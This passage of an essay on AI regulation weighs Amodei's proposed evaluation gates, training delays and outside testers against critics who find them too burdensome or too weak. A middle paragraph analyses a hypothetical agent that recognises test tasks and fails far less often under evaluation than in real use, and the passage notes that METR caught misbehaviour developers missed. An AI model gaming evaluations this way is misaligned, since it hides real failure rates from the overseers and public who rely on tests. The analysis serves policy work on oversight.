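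*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) expands this into five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on using new models to build their successors. The risk assessments would also cover training and use inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could stop training as well as release if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

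Suppose outsiders repeat the made-up test of the file agent with 200 fresh tasks, again allowing up to two failures, and the agent must pass both tests. An agent that fails in 3 per cent of tasks would pass one test about 6 per cent of the time, but both only 0.4 per cent of the time. An agent that fails in 0.5 per cent of tasks would pass one test 92 per cent of the time and both 85 per cent of the time. The second test would therefore stop nearly all the bad agents that passed the first by luck, but it would also almost double the number of good agents held back.

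An outside gate protects much less against gaming than against bad luck. An agent that fails in 3 per cent of real tasks but only 0.5 per cent of test tasks passes both gates 85 per cent of the time if it recognises the outsiders' test as easily as the developer's. To catch such a model, an outside gate needs different tests or access to records of real use. A law that provided for independent testers but gave them only black-box access for a week would mostly protect the public against bad luck.

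How much of a burden waiting is depends on how long the tests take. Sacks compares AI approval with that of aircraft and medicines, which can take years, and Amodei complains that a typical drug spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Twenty business days would be a much smaller burden, though not a trivial one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

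That delay also shows why critics distrust voluntary measures. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new run start. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. No similar disclosure backs the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. An embedded evaluator with access to the computing logs could check that wait, but Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will.

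Tech Trenches also objects that a company that has just completed an 81-billion-dollar share offering can handle government testing, an embedded evaluator and a wait of 60 to 90 days much more easily than a challenger can. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) supports this, since it says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation capacity over five years. A threshold based on computing power would exempt small developers, but not a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Public funding for the testers would reduce the larger company's advantage, and Anthropic would no longer be in the awkward position of being its evaluator's customer.

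Others think the proposed checks are too weak. thezvi notes that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Risk reports would also be easy for a company to game. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If no test could show that such a system was safe, a gate that depends on tests would be unsuitable for it.

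The wording of the law may matter more than its principles. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the risk was imminent and large, with damage above a billion dollars or over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those amounts are far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Imminence would be harder to show, because evaluations produce failure rates and capability scores, and a judge could accept all of them without being convinced that an attack was about to happen. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei wrote in a later essay that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

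Much of the dispute is about who should decide whether to release a model when the evidence is unclear. Under the companies' frameworks, the developer decides and bears the commercial cost of caution. Under a mandatory gate, an official decides, and may have little to gain from approving a model that later causes harm. People who fear a catastrophe more than a delay will accept that the official wrongly blocks some models, while those who fear political abuse or losing to China would rather the developer wrongly released some.

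Both sides have some evidence so far. METR found misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 4.6 had missed, and disagreed with the company about a threshold, so outside reviewers do catch problems that developers miss. The June order took models away from legitimate users with hours of notice, so worries about arbitrary power also have some basis. No gate at public release can prevent break-ins during testing, whoever controls it.

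Outside testers could easily provide better evidence by recording before each release whether they would block it and why, then publishing that verdict a few months later. The case for giving them a veto would weaken if the releases they opposed turned out no worse than the others, but if those releases caused most of the problems, it would be hard to defend leaving the final say with the developer.
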